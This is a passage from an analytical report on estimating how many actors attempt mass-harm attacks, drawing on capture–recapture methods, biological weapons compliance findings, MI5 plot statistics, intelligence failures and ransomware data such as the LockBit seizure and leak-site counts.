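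The two figures may not measure the same thing. Righetti describes the specialists' figure as an "intention rate", which could include people who never got far enough to cause an incident. Righetti gives no evidence for it beyond the specialists' conviction, but the public record can't show that they are wrong. If recorded epidemic attempts were also one-thirtieth of the total, Righetti's 0.01 per million would become 0.3. There is no reason to expect the same ratio, but the example shows that undercounting could cause a much larger error than chance.

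### Using the overlap between lists

One way to estimate the missing cases is to compare two incomplete lists. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to count animals. They catch some, mark them and release them, then catch a second batch. If 40% of the second batch have marks, the first catch probably included about 40% of the population. Cheng, Eck and Crawford (2020), in *Estimating the size of a hidden finite set*, give the standard formula:

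N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two lists, m is the number of cases on both, and N is the estimated total.

Suppose a police file contains 40 plots and a newspaper archive contains 30, with 12 on both. The estimated total is 40 × 30 / 12 = 100. The lists contain 58 different plots between them, so an estimated 42 are on neither. The formula tends to overestimate when the overlap is small, and a less biased version, (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1, gives about 97. Chance could easily move the overlap to 10 or 14, which would change the simple estimate to 120 or 86. With only two or three recorded cases, as with deliberate epidemics, the overlap is too small for the method to be useful.

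The formula also requires the lists to be independent, meaning that a plot on one list is no more or less likely than any other to be on the second. If journalists learn about plots from police press releases, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low. For example, if there were 200 plots, independent lists of 40 and 30 would share about six. If press releases doubled the overlap to 12, the formula would give an estimate of only 100. If the police instead keep their cases out of the news, the overlap will be too small and the estimate too high.

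Lists can also overlap too much without any copying. HRDAG (2015), a group that analyses data on human rights abuses, points out that lists of homicides are more likely to include well-known victims and killings in daylight, in cities and in front of witnesses. Two lists may share these cases and miss the rest, which makes the estimate too low.

A third list lets analysts estimate some of this dependence. *Estimating The Number Of Ransomware Attacks* (Meurs, Junger and colleagues, 2025) combined police reports, the records of a firm that helps victims recover, and the websites where gangs expose victims who don't pay. For 2019 to 2022, the lists contained 57 of an estimated 138 attacks on large Dutch companies and 88 of an estimated 219 on medium-sized ones. These figures don't show how many crews carried out the attacks.

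The result is sensitive to assumptions about how the lists are related. When Meurs and colleagues allowed for dependence between police reports and the gangs' websites, the estimated number of unrecorded attacks rose from 81 to 169 for large companies and from 131 to 274 for medium-sized ones. This model fits better by one standard measure, and the simpler model fits better by another. Meurs and colleagues kept the simpler model, partly because the higher estimates fell back to 81 and 130 when they left out small companies, for which the estimates were unstable.

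Meurs and colleagues also consider their results close to those of a national survey, but the comparison is weaker than it looks. They estimate a yearly risk of 1.3% for large companies, while the survey found 4.0% in 2021 and 2.3% in 2022. The interval they use to show agreement covers four years of attacks instead of one. The survey may also include failed attacks and companies affected only indirectly, which would explain some of the gap.

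A single list of offenders can be enough to estimate how many were never arrested, if the same person can appear on it more than once. Suppose the police arrest 90 people once and 10 people twice. Under a Poisson model, the average number of arrests per offender is twice the ratio of 10 to 90, or about 0.22. Dividing 90 by this average gives about 405 offenders whom the police never arrested. *Capture recapture to estimate criminal populations* describes a more elaborate version, with Dutch domestic-violence offenders as an example.

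Bouchard, Morselli and Macdonald (2019), in *Estimating risks of arrest and criminal populations*, used arrests and rearrests in Quebec to estimate how many people were at risk of arrest for offences involving amphetamine-type drugs. The police had arrested 4,989 people, about 12% of an estimated 42,541 (interval 36,936 to 48,145). The interval is fairly narrow because the sample is large, but it depends on the model being right. The two main complications, according to *Estimating the size of criminal populations*, are that some offenders are easier to catch than others and that contact with the police changes people's behaviour. Offenders who become more careful after an arrest make the estimate too high, and those who almost never get caught make it too low.

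Repeat arrests are little help with terrorism, since police rarely arrest the same person twice for planning a mass killing. Edward Kaplan, a professor at Yale, instead used the duration of plots to estimate how many were under way. According to CISAC's talk summary *Terror Queues and the Duration of Terror Plots*, Kaplan studied 30 jihadist plots in the United States and estimated that they lasted nine months on average and that about three were active at any time since September 2001. Dividing three active plots by the average duration of three-quarters of a year gives about four new plots a year.

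The number of plots under way at once depends heavily on when analysts consider a plot to have begun. If they counted from the first preparatory act, and all plots lasted the roughly five years that Smith and colleagues found for lone attackers, the same four new plots a year would mean about 21 active at once. Kaplan's durations also come from plots that ended in an arrest, an attempt or an attack, so they don't cover plots that people quietly abandoned.

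Kaplan's *Terror Queues* estimates the number of undetected plots by treating plots as customers in a queue and undercover agents as the staff who serve them. An analyst can then infer how many plots are still waiting for an agent from how busy the agents are, but probably only the agencies that employ the agents have data on their workload.

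## Government and intelligence counts of state programmes and suspects

Police forces and intelligence agencies learn about weapons programmes and plots that the press never reports. They keep most of this information secret, but governments publish some totals and some judgements about particular countries. These are often the only figures available for states and for people who haven't yet acted.

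### States with biological weapons programmes

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans its members from developing or keeping biological weapons. It had 186 members at the end of 2024. Each year the US State Department tells Congress which of them it believes are breaking the treaty. In its 2025 report, *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements*, which covers 2024, the department judges that Russia and North Korea have offensive programmes, but it expresses only "concerns" about China and Iran.

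| State | Finding | What the department believes |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Violation | It "maintains an offensive biological warfare program" inherited from the Soviet Union |
| North Korea | Violation | It has a dedicated national programme, and has had the capability since at least the 1960s |
| Iran | Concern | It "has not abandoned its intention" to do offensive research and development |
| China | Concern | It had a programme until at least the late 1980s and may not have eliminated it |

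A violation means the US government has determined that a state broke the treaty. A concern means it has reason to think a state may have broken the treaty, but legal or factual doubts remain. Neither term corresponds to a probability, so the analyst has to supply one. Suppose each of the two definite findings has a 95% chance of being right. If Iran and China each have a 10% chance of running a programme today, the expected number of states with programmes is 2.1. If the chance is 60% each, it is 3.1. These percentages are invented, but they suggest that doubt about the four named countries changes the count only modestly.

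The count also depends on the department's definition of a programme, which requires a "leadership-approved effort" to acquire, develop, produce or keep biological agents for possible use as weapons. The department believes that Iran could redirect legitimate research to weapons if its leaders demanded it, but doesn't know whether they have ordered anyone to preserve that option. Iran therefore belongs in the capable pool, but it is unclear whether it belongs in the active pool. The capable pool presumably contains many more than four states, since it would include most countries with a modern vaccine industry.

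The count of two includes only public findings. The department puts some findings in secret annexes, so a country's absence from the public version doesn't mean the department has cleared it. The department also assesses the United States' own compliance, and finds no violations.

Governments have to rely on intelligence because the biological weapons treaty has no inspectors. INSS's *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap* argues that this weakens both detection and deterrence. Members are supposed to exchange information every year, but only a little over 110 did so in 2024. Russia consistently declares "nothing new", and North Korea last submitted a form in 1990. China files every year but has never mentioned the programme that the United States believes it had. The chemical weapons treaty provides for inspections, and more than 500 of them have verified that China dismantled the small chemical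 programme it declared, according to the Arms Control Association's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance*. Biological weapons are unlikely to get a similar system soon. SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies armaments, says the 2025 talks on strengthening the biological weapons treaty ended in procedural deadlock.

The department's wording on Russia has also changed back and forth. In 2005 it accused Moscow of still maintaining an offensive programme (Arms Control Association, 2005). By 2012 it considered it "unclear" whether Russia had met its obligations, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Annual Compliance Report*. In 2018 and 2019, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes, the department said it could not conclude from the available information that Russia had complied. It now believes that Russia absorbed the Soviet programme and never dismantled it.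 If that is right, an analyst who counted only definite findings would have taken Russia off the list and later put it back, although the programme existed throughout.

### States and groups that carry out cyberattacks

Public counts of states with offensive cyber capabilities are mostly in the thirties. American intelligence chiefs told the Senate in January 2017 that more than 30 countries were developing such capabilities. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, has listed 34 countries suspected of sponsoring cyber operations since 2005. The totals are close but measure different things, because a country can build a capability without using it, or sponsor an operation with tools it bought. Neither total separates the few states that can run operations at OC4 or OC5 from the rest.

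Counts of groups vary far more. ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods run by the American non-profit MITRE, listed about 170 groups in 2025, including criminal ones. The security company CrowdStrike had named 257 adversaries by early 2025, and Google's Mandiant was tracking more than 4,000 groups in 2024. Microsoft counted 160 state groups alone in 2023 and more than 600 in 2024. Most of that rise probably reflects a change in what Microsoft counts, because hostile governments are very unlikely to have set up 440 new units in a year.

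These companies infer which groups exist from malicious software, rented servers, working hours and choices of target, sorting these traces into clusters that seem to share an operator. Mandiant's total is so high because it gives a provisional number to each cluster it can't yet explain, and may later merge several of them. MITRE relies on published reports, so its catalogue misses groups that nobody has written about.

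Each company sees different victims, so its clusters rarely match a competitor's exactly, and it gives them its own names. One unit of Russian military intelligence is called Sandworm, Voodoo Bear, Seashell Blizzard and APT44. Conversely, researchers use the single name Lazarus for several North Korean teams. In 2025 Microsoft and CrowdStrike compared their lists and matched more than 80 names.

Within one company's data, splitting a unit into four groups needn't distort the total number of attempts, because the number of actors is four times too high but the attempts per actor are a quarter of the true figure. These errors no longer cancel if an analyst takes the number of groups from Microsoft and the number of operations per state from RAND.

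Some officials give a share of attacks instead of a number of attackers. The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre blames hostile states for 75% of cyberattacks on the country's infrastructure, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. Converting that percentage into a number of attempts by states requires the total number of attempts. The percentage also depends on which attacks investigators notice and trace, and they probably put the most effort into those that appear to come from a state.

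### Holding a weapon, preparing an attack and using it

A month of work on a weapon is reasonable evidence that an individual intends to use it, but a state can employ hundreds of weapons scientists for decades and never attack anyone. By Righetti's threshold, Russia would always be making an attempt, so for states an attempt needs to be defined as holding a programme, preparing a particular attack or carrying one out.

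Moscow's programme, counted from 1975, and North Korea's, counted from the 1960s, have existed for about 110 years combined. Neither state has carried out a confirmed biological attack that caused mass casualties. The rule of three gives an upper limit on the rate of such attacks of 3/110, or about 2.7% per programme per year. This limit is not very reliable because it assumes a constant rate, while a state's decision to use such a weapon depends on whether it expects retaliation. A leader about to lose power in a war has much less to fear from retaliation than the same leader in peacetime, and the 110 years may include few such moments.

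Deterrence also seems weaker for small attacks that a state can deny. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns*, the State Department found in 2022 that Russia had used chemical weapons twice in recent years, both times in attempts to assassinate particular opponents. An analyst who multiplied those two uses by the deaths expected from a military attack would greatly overstate the harm.

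RAND estimates that each top cyber power carries out more than 100 OC4 operations a year. That rate would be far too high for biological attacks, but much of the cyber activity is spying, which rarely provokes retaliation. Destructive operations need a separate rate. Implants that a state places in another country's networks and leaves unused also need their own rate, because they are closer to preparation than to use.

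A state can also add to the danger from other tiers without attacking anyone. During American military operations in Iran, the Congressional Research Service warned in *Security of Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD)-Related Materials in the Iran Conflict* (2026) that such materials may be more likely to reach terrorist groups when they are in conflict zones. The State Department's finding on Iran covers 2024, before those operations, so it may be out of date.

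States also hire attackers from lower tiers. Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's domestic security service, MI5, said in October 2026 that Russia had turned to paid criminals after other countries expelled more than 1,000 of its officials. Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026) reports that Iran also uses criminals, and that operations connected to Iran had led to more than 50 arrests in Britain. The state supplies the motive and the money in such cases, but the chance of success depends largely on the skill of the people it hires. An estimate that counts the state as the actor and gives hired criminals the success rate of its intelligence service would overestimate what they can do.

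McCallum said that MI5's caseload of state threats had quadrupled in a decade and was now about as large as its terrorism work, according to CNN's *UK in ‘new era of national security’ as AI supercharges rising threats* (2026). A year earlier he had reported a 35% rise in the number of people under investigation for state threats and more than 20 potentially lethal plots backed by Iran (Al-Monitor, 2025). The 50 arrests and the 20 plots come from different speeches and may cover different periods, so dividing one by the other may not give the number of people per plot.

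### Suspects and disrupted plots

British officials publish unusually many figures on terrorism. They regularly announce how many "late-stage" plots MI5 and the police have stopped, but the period covered changes from one announcement to the next:

| Period | Plots disrupted | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Four years to September 2021 | 31 | 7.8 |
| July 2021 to November 2022 | 8 | 6.0 |
| 2017 to October 2024 | 43 | 5.5 |
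| 2020 onwards, a little over five years | 19 | about 3.5 |

The figures come, in order, from Reuters' *UK has foiled 31 terror plots in the last four years* (2021), RUSI's *The Evolving Terror Threat to the UK*, ABC News' *MI5 spy chief says Russia and Iran are behind a 'staggering' rise*, and Counter Terrorism Policing, the national police network.

The last two rows together show a drop in the yearly number of plots that the total since 2017 does not show by itself. At most 19 of the 43 plots can date from 2020 or later, so at least 24 date from 2017 to 2019. That is eight or more a year, over twice the later rate. Fewer people may have been plotting after 2019, or the authorities may have been stopping plots before they reached a late stage.

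To turn plots into a rate per suspect, one also needs the number of suspects, and there are several candidates. In 2017, according to HSToday, MI5 had about 3,000 people under active investigation and a further 20,000 whom it had investigated in the past. A later government report put everyone it knew of as a potential threat at more than 43,000. In HSToday's *Terror Police Reveal They Stopped 19 ‘Late-Stage’ UK Attack Plots*, the head of counterterrorism policing speaks of 1,000 dangerous extremists under monitoring. Dividing 3.5 plots a year by each gives:

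| Who counts as a suspect | Number | Plots per 1,000 suspects per year |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous extremists under monitoring | 1,000 | 3.5 |
| People under active investigation | 3,000 | 1.2 |
| Everyone known as a potential threat | 43,000 | 0.08 |

The highest ratio is 43 times the lowest only because they use different denominators. The figure of 3,000 is from 2017, and combining it with the plot rate for 2017 to 2019 would raise the middle ratio from 1.2 to at least 2.7.

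None of these ratios is an attempt rate. The numerator leaves out attacks that the authorities failed to stop. There were three of these between July 2021 and November 2022, compared with eight disrupted plots. The numerator also leaves out plots that ended early, and it counts a plot by four people the same as a plot by one. Some plotters may have been unknown to MI5 until shortly before their arrest, in which case the numerator includes their plots even though they were never among the suspects counted in the denominator.

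The number of active suspects, used as the denominator, combines people who pose different levels of threat. Counter Terrorism Policing is working with MI5 on more than 800 investigations involving "thousands" of suspects, some of whom may have planned an attack while others shared propaganda or sent money. The number also depends on staffing. Counter Terrorism Policing explains in its *CTP Our Mission Factsheet* (2025) that investigations can't stay open indefinitely, which leaves tens of thousands of suspects whose cases are closed. If MI5 hired more investigators and kept more cases open, the number of active suspects would rise and the plots per suspect would fall, even if nobody's behaviour changed.

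People also move on and off the list. If 3,000 people are under investigation at any time and each case lasts six months, MI5 investigates about 6,000 people in a year. The rate of 1.2 plots is then per 1,000 person-years of investigation, and the rate per 1,000 people investigated is 0.6.

American figures have the same weakness. The director of the FBI told the Senate in 2021 that the bureau had about 2,700 domestic terrorism investigations. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 9,049 open cases related to domestic terrorism for the same year. The two must have counted different things, so an analyst who used one figure for an early year and the other for a later year would mistake the difference in counting for a change in the number of cases.

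Dividing by the whole population avoids having to decide who counts as a suspect. Britain has about 69 million people, so 3.5 disrupted plots a year come to about 0.05 per million people per year. Righetti's rate for attempts at a deliberate epidemic is 0.01 per million science graduates, a fifth as high, although the British figure covers every kind of terrorist attack. The two rates are close partly because the British count starts at a much later stage than Righetti's. Their closeness is still surprising, and is one reason to suspect that late-stage plots are a small fraction of all attempts, or that Righetti's rate is too high.

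### Three cases where the truth came out

Outsiders can check an intelligence estimate only in the few cases where defectors, inspectors or the attackers themselves later revealed what had been going on.

The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention in 1975 while running the largest biological weapons programme in history. The US government first formally addressed Soviet non-compliance in January 1984. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Soviet scientist, defected to Britain. By most accounts, he described a programme about ten times as large as Western agencies had suspected, much of it hidden in supposedly civilian research institutes. President Boris Yeltsin confirmed the programme in April 1992.

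A count of states with programmes would have been right from 1984 at the latest, since it would have included the Soviet Union. Estimates of the programme's size were wrong, and so were estimates of the harm it could have done. For the top tier, an estimate of N can be exactly right while h is wrong by a factor of ten. Secret programmes that share buildings and staff with legitimate science tend to look smaller than they are, because outsiders can attribute most of what they see to the legitimate work.

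In Iraq's case, by contrast, American intelligence agencies overestimated the weapons programmes. In October 2002 they told Congress that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. After the invasion in March 2003, a search team called the Iraq Survey Group found no stockpiles beyond scattered leftovers from before 1991. It also found no direct evidence of work on biological weapons after 1996. In 2005 a presidential commission concluded that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgements about Iraq's weapons.

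After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq's nuclear programme was much further along than American agencies had believed. That mistake made analysts more willing to treat a lack of evidence as proof of good hiding, so one underestimate helped to cause the next overestimate. Errors linked in this way don't average out as independent ones would. Much of the case for mobile biological laboratories also came from a single defector, codenamed Curveball, who later admitted making up his story. His claims appeared in many reports, which made them look better supported than they were.

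Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect, doesn't seem to have been on any intelligence agency's list of likely users of chemical or biological weapons. From 1990 it tried several times to spread biological agents, and no outsider recognised these attempts as attacks. In June 1994 it released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto, killing eight people, and for months the police suspected a local man whose wife was among the injured. The authorities raided the sect's main compound only after it attacked the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing 13 people and injuring thousands.

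Japanese police were reluctant to investigate a legally recognised religion, and American agencies weren't watching foreign sects for this kind of threat. The official count of such groups was therefore zero because nobody was looking for them, not because a search had found none. The rule of three can't correct for this, since it assumes that any event would have been seen. If Aum counts as one full case in Rose Hadshar's estimate of about 2.5 organisations that would have wanted a contagious agent, missing it would have cut the total by 40%.

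Two of the three errors were undercounts, but these cases can't show how often agencies undercount. They are famous because the agencies got them wrong, and governments seldom hold inquiries into estimates that were right. The cases are mainly useful for setting the width of a range. For states under close observation, the count could plausibly be off by one or two, and the size of a programme by a factor of ten. For small groups, an official count of zero should have almost no influence on the estimate unless the agency can show that it was looking for such groups.

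### Whether classified data would help

Agencies hold much better data than they publish. MI5 knows which of its past suspects later joined a plot, how long that took, and which ones lost interest. To take invented numbers, if it followed 20,000 suspects for five years after closing their cases and 20 of them took part in a plot, the rate would be 20 people per 100,000 person-years, or 0.2 per 1,000 suspects per year. Both the numerator and the denominator would count people. MI5 could presumably do this calculation with real data. Classified files could also test the specialists' claim that most American ricin attempts go unrecorded. Either result would greatly help a developer decide whether to release a model's weights, even if agencies published only a single number with a range.

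The first argument against relying on secret evidence comes from Iraq, where the agencies had access to all of it. The classified 2002 estimate included dissents and caveats that the government left out of the public version, so outsiders saw more confidence than the analysts had. A developer that received one number from an agency would face the same risk, because it couldn't see how many sources the number rested on or whether another agency disagreed.

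Incentives make this worse, and critics disagree about their direction. The Federation of American Scientists complained in *The State Department’s Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* that an edition from President Trump's first term offered little evidence for its accusations. The Heritage Foundation complained that the 2012 edition reflected the Obama administration's policy preferences, and that the department had long tolerated Russian violations. A government has reason to find cheating if it wants to leave a treaty and to overlook it if it wants to keep the treaty. A security service that needs money has reason to emphasise its workload. Readers can't work out how far to correct for these incentives without the underlying evidence.

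The argument for classified data is much stronger for suspects than for state programmes. An agency that follows thousands of people learns every year which plots succeeded, failed or were abandoned, so it can compare its expectations with what happened. An agency assessing a secret weapons programme may wait decades to learn the truth, as the Soviet case shows, and more secret reports of the same kind won't necessarily make its estimate more accurate.

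MI5 could resolve some of the uncertainty about suspects without revealing secrets. It could publish the number of disrupted plots for each calendar year, the number of people in each plot, and a fixed definition of "late-stage". That would tell plotters very little, and researchers would no longer have to work out the trend by subtracting the total given in one speech from the total in another.

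## Observing the criminal market for cyberattacks

Cybercriminals attack far more often than terrorists do, and they leave traces that outsiders can count, such as forum posts, lists of victims and ransom payments. Most of these traces show attacks, victims or money, and are of little use for estimating how many attackers there are. The best view of the attackers themselves came in February 2024, when police took over the systems of LockBit, then one of the largest ransomware operations.

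### What the LockBit seizure revealed

LockBit rented out its software. Its operators wrote the ransomware and ran the servers, while affiliates (individuals or crews) broke into networks and extorted the victims for a share of the ransom. The National Crime Agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned*, an account that the British agency published in May 2024, gives the number of affiliates who reached each stage:

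| Stage | Affiliates | Share of all affiliates |
|---|---|---|
| Used LockBit's services | 194 | 100% |
| Built an attack | 148 | 76% |
| Negotiated with a victim | 119 | 61% |
| Apparently received a ransom | 80 | 41% |

The last row leaves out 39 affiliates who negotiated but apparently never got any money. Another 75 never negotiated, so up to 114 affiliates paid thousands to join and earned nothing.

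Any of the four numbers could serve as a count of actors. If joining LockBit counts as trying, there are 194. If trying means launching an attack, there are between 119 and 148, because 29 affiliates built attacks but never negotiated. Some of those 29 probably attacked companies that ignored them, and others may never have used what they built. Only 80 affiliates showed that they could carry an attack through to payment. The 114 who earned nothing may matter most for a decision about releasing a model's weights, because they had the motive and the tools and may have lacked only skill.

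Affiliates built more than 7,000 attacks between June 2022 and February 2024, and at least 2,110 victims entered some degree of negotiation. That averages about 47 builds per affiliate who built any and 18 negotiations per affiliate who negotiated. Estimates of attempts per affiliate could range from 11, if the negotiations are divided by all 194 affiliates, to 88, if the builds are divided by the 80 successful ones. Builds are also an uncertain measure of attacks, since an affiliate could build several for one victim or leave one unused.

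Affiliates vary widely around these averages. One who attacked a children's hospital in December 2022 stayed with LockBit, built another 127 attacks and negotiated with 50 victims, even though LockBit had publicly apologised and said it had expelled the attacker.

The 194 affiliates include groups as well as individuals. TechRadar's *LockBit registered nearly 200 "affiliates" over the past two years* gives an earlier count from the same seizure, of 187 "groups and individuals" registered between January 2022 and February 2024. If many of the affiliates were groups, the number of people was considerably higher than 194.

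LockBit was also only one brand, which officials believed accounted for 25% of all ransomware attacks, according to The Record's *Police plan week of LockBit revelations after capturing ‘unprecedented’ intelligence*. Multiplying its 194 affiliates by four to get a total for all brands would count anyone who worked for several brands more than once. This is one of the complications in estimating the size of a tier from affiliate counts.

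After the seizure, the number of active LockBit affiliates fell to 69. The agency's data don't show how many of the others gave up crime and how many went to work for a competitor.

### Leak sites

Many ransomware groups run a leak site, where they name victims and threaten to publish stolen files. Security companies copy these lists of victims, which are the source of most regular statistics on ransomware.

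Trackers that use the same method get similar totals. For July to September 2025, Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q3 2025* (2025) gives 1,592 new victims. GuidePoint Security's *Q3 2025 Ransomware and Cyber Threat Insights* (2025) attributes 234 victims, or 15% of its total, to the group Qilin, which implies a total of about 1,560. The totals for the same months of 2026 are much higher. Coker's *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (2026) reports that the research firm Comparitech counted 2,627 claimed attacks, and Palmer's *Ransomware Attacks Rise as Rival Gangs Vie For Market Supremacy* (2026) gives a total of almost 3,000. Palmer's *Ransomware Attacks Reach Record High for 2026* (2026) reports that the security company NCC counted 1,073 victims in August alone.

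Emsisoft's *The State of Ransomware in Q2 2026* (2026) compares two trackers, which recorded 24,278 and 24,270 claims between January 2023 and June 2026. Both trackers collect claims from the same criminals' websites, so the close match mainly shows that they copy accurately, though Emsisoft takes it as a sign that the data are reliable. Neither tracker includes victims whom no group has listed, and the two lists can't be used to estimate their number by capture–recapture, which needs independent lists.

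Unlisted victims are the largest gap in leak-site data. Groups mostly use the sites to expose victims who refuse to pay, so a company that pays quickly may never appear. LockBit's site listed a little over 2,000 victims over several years, while its affiliates built more than 7,000 attacks in about 20 months. The Record cites evidence that the true number of ransomware victims is orders of magnitude larger than the number listed.

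Some errors inflate the count of attacks on leak sites. CYFIRMA's *Tracking Ransomware* (2026) warns that the groups' claims may include duplicate, disputed or old victims. The National Crime Agency says that after the seizure, LockBit opened a new site and padded it with earlier victims and with attacks that used other groups' ransomware. Still, leak sites almost certainly undercount attacks overall.

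The undercount shrinks when fewer victims pay. Coveware's *Why zero day downstream mass data extortion campaigns are losing their bite* (2026) reports that ransom payment rates are at record lows. Suppose groups attack 100 companies and list every one that refuses to pay. If the share that pay falls from 50% to 25%, the number of listed victims rises from 50 to 75, even though the number of attacks is the same. Falling payment rates could therefore explain part of the recent rise in listings.

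Counts of groups vary more than counts of victims. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q1 2026* (2026) covers more than 70 active leak sites and 2,122 new victims. Help Net Security's *Ransomware in 2026* (2026) reports that the risk-rating company Black Kite counted 146 active groups by June. Much of this difference may come from how long a tracker considers a group active after its last claim. In the week to 9 September 2026, eCrime.ch's *Weekly Ransomware & Data Leak Intelligence* (2026) found that 40 groups made claims while 101 leak sites were online.

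Neither number is close to a count of attackers. A tracker would count LockBit as one group, even though it had 194 affiliates, and would count criminals who change their group's name as a new group. Black Kite recorded 61 new groups in the year to March 2026, but an unknown share of their members must already have been working in ransomware. The number of named groups therefore understates the number of people and probably overstates the number of separate organisations.

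The groups also vary widely in size. Emsisoft counts a group as active in any month when it claims at least one victim, so a group with a single claim counts the same as Qilin, which claimed 665 victims in the first half of 2026.

### Payments

Victims usually pay ransoms in cryptocurrency, and Bitcoin and most other cryptocurrencies record transfers on a public ledger called a blockchain. Analysts work out which addresses belong to a gang and add up the money arriving there. This evidence of success doesn't depend on the criminals' own claims. This method leaves out victims who refused to pay and addresses that analysts haven't identified, so it normally underestimates both income and attacks. It can overestimate them if a gang's addresses also receive money from other crimes.

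Two estimates of LockBit's income show how uncertain such figures are. TRM Labs' *UK's NCA, U.S. DOJ, FBI and Europol Disrupt Lockbit Ransomware Group* estimates that addresses controlled by LockBit's administrators and affiliates had received more than $200 million since 2022. According to Hogan Lovells' *National Crime Agency disrupts LockBit’s enterprise*, the US Justice Department put the ransoms at more than $120 million, even though LockBit had by then been operating for four years. The department may have counted only payments it could link to a particular victim.

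Neither total gives the number of successful attacks. A total of $200 million represents 400 payments if the average ransom was $500,000, but only 200 if the average was $1 million. Counting addresses doesn't give the number of criminals either, because one person can create thousands of addresses.

### Forums

Criminals use forums to sell stolen passwords, rent out malware and recruit partners. Researchers can count the accounts and see who posts, how often and about what. Forums are one of the few sources that cover people who haven't yet attacked anyone, so they could help researchers estimate how many people are capable of attacking as well as how many do.

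The number of accounts on a forum is a poor estimate of the number of offenders, however. Suppose a forum has 10,000 accounts belonging to 6,000 people, but only 1,000 of those people post, and some of them are police officers, researchers or teenagers showing off. Counting accounts would overstate the number of offenders at least tenfold. It would also miss criminals who deal only with people they already know, who probably include many of the most skilled.

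Police operations against forums also interrupt the data. Authorities seized RAMP and LeakBase in 2026, after earlier operations against Nulled, Cracked and XSS, according to TechNadu's *Kaspersky 2026 Ransomware Report Details Shifting Threats* (2026). When members register again on other forums, the cumulative number of accounts rises even if some members have quit.

Estimates of the size of whole communities tend to be very rough. In *Tracking the unseen*, Doyle and Moschetta describe the Com, which Europol had trouble classifying, as a shifting community of more than a thousand mostly young hackers. They don't explain where that number comes from, and it is only a lower limit.

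### Sensors and the 493 million attempts

The firewall maker SonicWall reported 493 million ransomware attempts worldwide in 2022, or about 41 million a month. According to Emsisoft, leak sites listed just over 2,000 victims in the first half of 2023, or roughly 340 a month. The monthly number of reported attempts was about 120,000 times the monthly number of listed victims.

Both can be right, because they count different events. SonicWall's devices record an attempt when they detect and block ransomware on a customer's network. If a criminal sends the same infected attachment to 50,000 addresses that the company protects, the devices can record 50,000 attempts from one person's decision. A leak site has an entry only if someone broke in, demanded money, probably didn't get it, and chose to publish the victim's name.

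If there were 1,000 ransomware crews, the sensor data would give 493,000 attempts per crew per year, and the leak sites would give about four attempts. Either rate can be used only with a success rate that counts the same events as attempts.

Honeypots, which are decoy computers that no legitimate user has any reason to contact, have a similar problem. Researchers can treat every connection to them as suspicious, so they are good for detecting automated scanning and measuring how soon attackers start using a newly discovered flaw. But one person who controls 10,000 hijacked devices looks like 10,000 attackers. Honeypots also miss criminals who pick a company for its revenue and buy a stolen password to get in. Both kinds of sensor data therefore overstate the number of attackers and overrepresent the least skilled tiers.

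### Surveys of victims and reports to the police

A survey of randomly chosen companies can find attacks that were never posted on a leak site or reported to the police. Britain's science and technology department, DSIT, runs one of the most detailed, and the latest edition is the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026). Interviewers questioned 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025 about the previous 12 months.

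The survey found that 43% of businesses, or about 612,000, had identified a breach or attack. Most of these incidents were phishing, meaning fraudulent messages that try to get staff to reveal passwords or open a file. Only 19% of businesses had an incident that met the legal definition of a cybercrime, or 3% if phishing is excluded. About 9,000 businesses were victims of ransomware crime.

Check Point counted about 7,700 victims listed on leak sites worldwide in the year from April 2025. The survey therefore implies that Britain alone had more ransomware victims than all those sites listed over roughly the same period. Many of the British victims were probably small firms that criminals didn't bother to list.

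The estimate of 9,000 is itself imprecise. It comes from the 3% of cybercrime victims who reported ransomware, about 15 of the 511 victims in the sample. With so few cases, sampling error alone gives a 95% interval of roughly 5,000 to 15,000, without accounting for how the survey weights large and small firms.

False answers could be a bigger problem. Florêncio and Herley (2011) point out in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* that a survey can't measure something rarer than the rate at which people misreport it. Ransomware crime affected about 0.6% of British businesses. If one business in 200 mistook a threatening email for ransomware, that would account for about 7,000 of the 9,000 victims, and a larger sample wouldn't correct the error.

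Refusals to answer can also distort the result. In one of Florêncio and Herley's examples, half of victims respond but only a tenth of non-victims do, so victims are heavily overrepresented. But companies can't report attacks they never noticed, so DSIT thinks its figures may be too low.

The survey and the leak sites also show opposite trends. The share of businesses reporting any ransomware attack fell from 3% to 1% in a year, while the number of listed victims worldwide rose. The trend in Britain may have differed from the trend elsewhere, groups may have moved to larger targets, or more victims may have refused to pay. It is hard to tell from these two sources whether attempts rose or fell.

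Police and other official reports miss most victims. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) collects several estimates of the share of victims who report. The head of the FBI's complaint centre put it at 10–12% in 2016, and estimates for businesses run from about 10% to 18%. In the British survey, 40% of businesses that identified a breach reported their most disruptive one to someone outside the company, though not necessarily to the police. Among those that told nobody, 72% said the breach wasn't significant enough to report. Complaint data therefore understate the number of attacks and probably overstate how serious the typical one is.

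### What cybercrime costs the world

Analysts can use the total cost of cybercrime to catch a bad estimate, though not to work out how many attackers there are. If multiplying actors, attempts, success rates and harm gives a baseline for ransomware larger than the cost of all cybercrime, at least one of the four factors is wrong. Published totals have ranged from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars a year, which is too wide a range for this check.

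Lukosiute and colleagues, writing for the research organisation GovAI, examined 27 estimates of the cost of cybercrime and built their own from what they considered the best evidence. Their estimate is about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. It includes stolen money, the cost of dealing with incidents, and spending on defence, but excludes losses that are harder to measure, such as stolen designs and damaged reputations.

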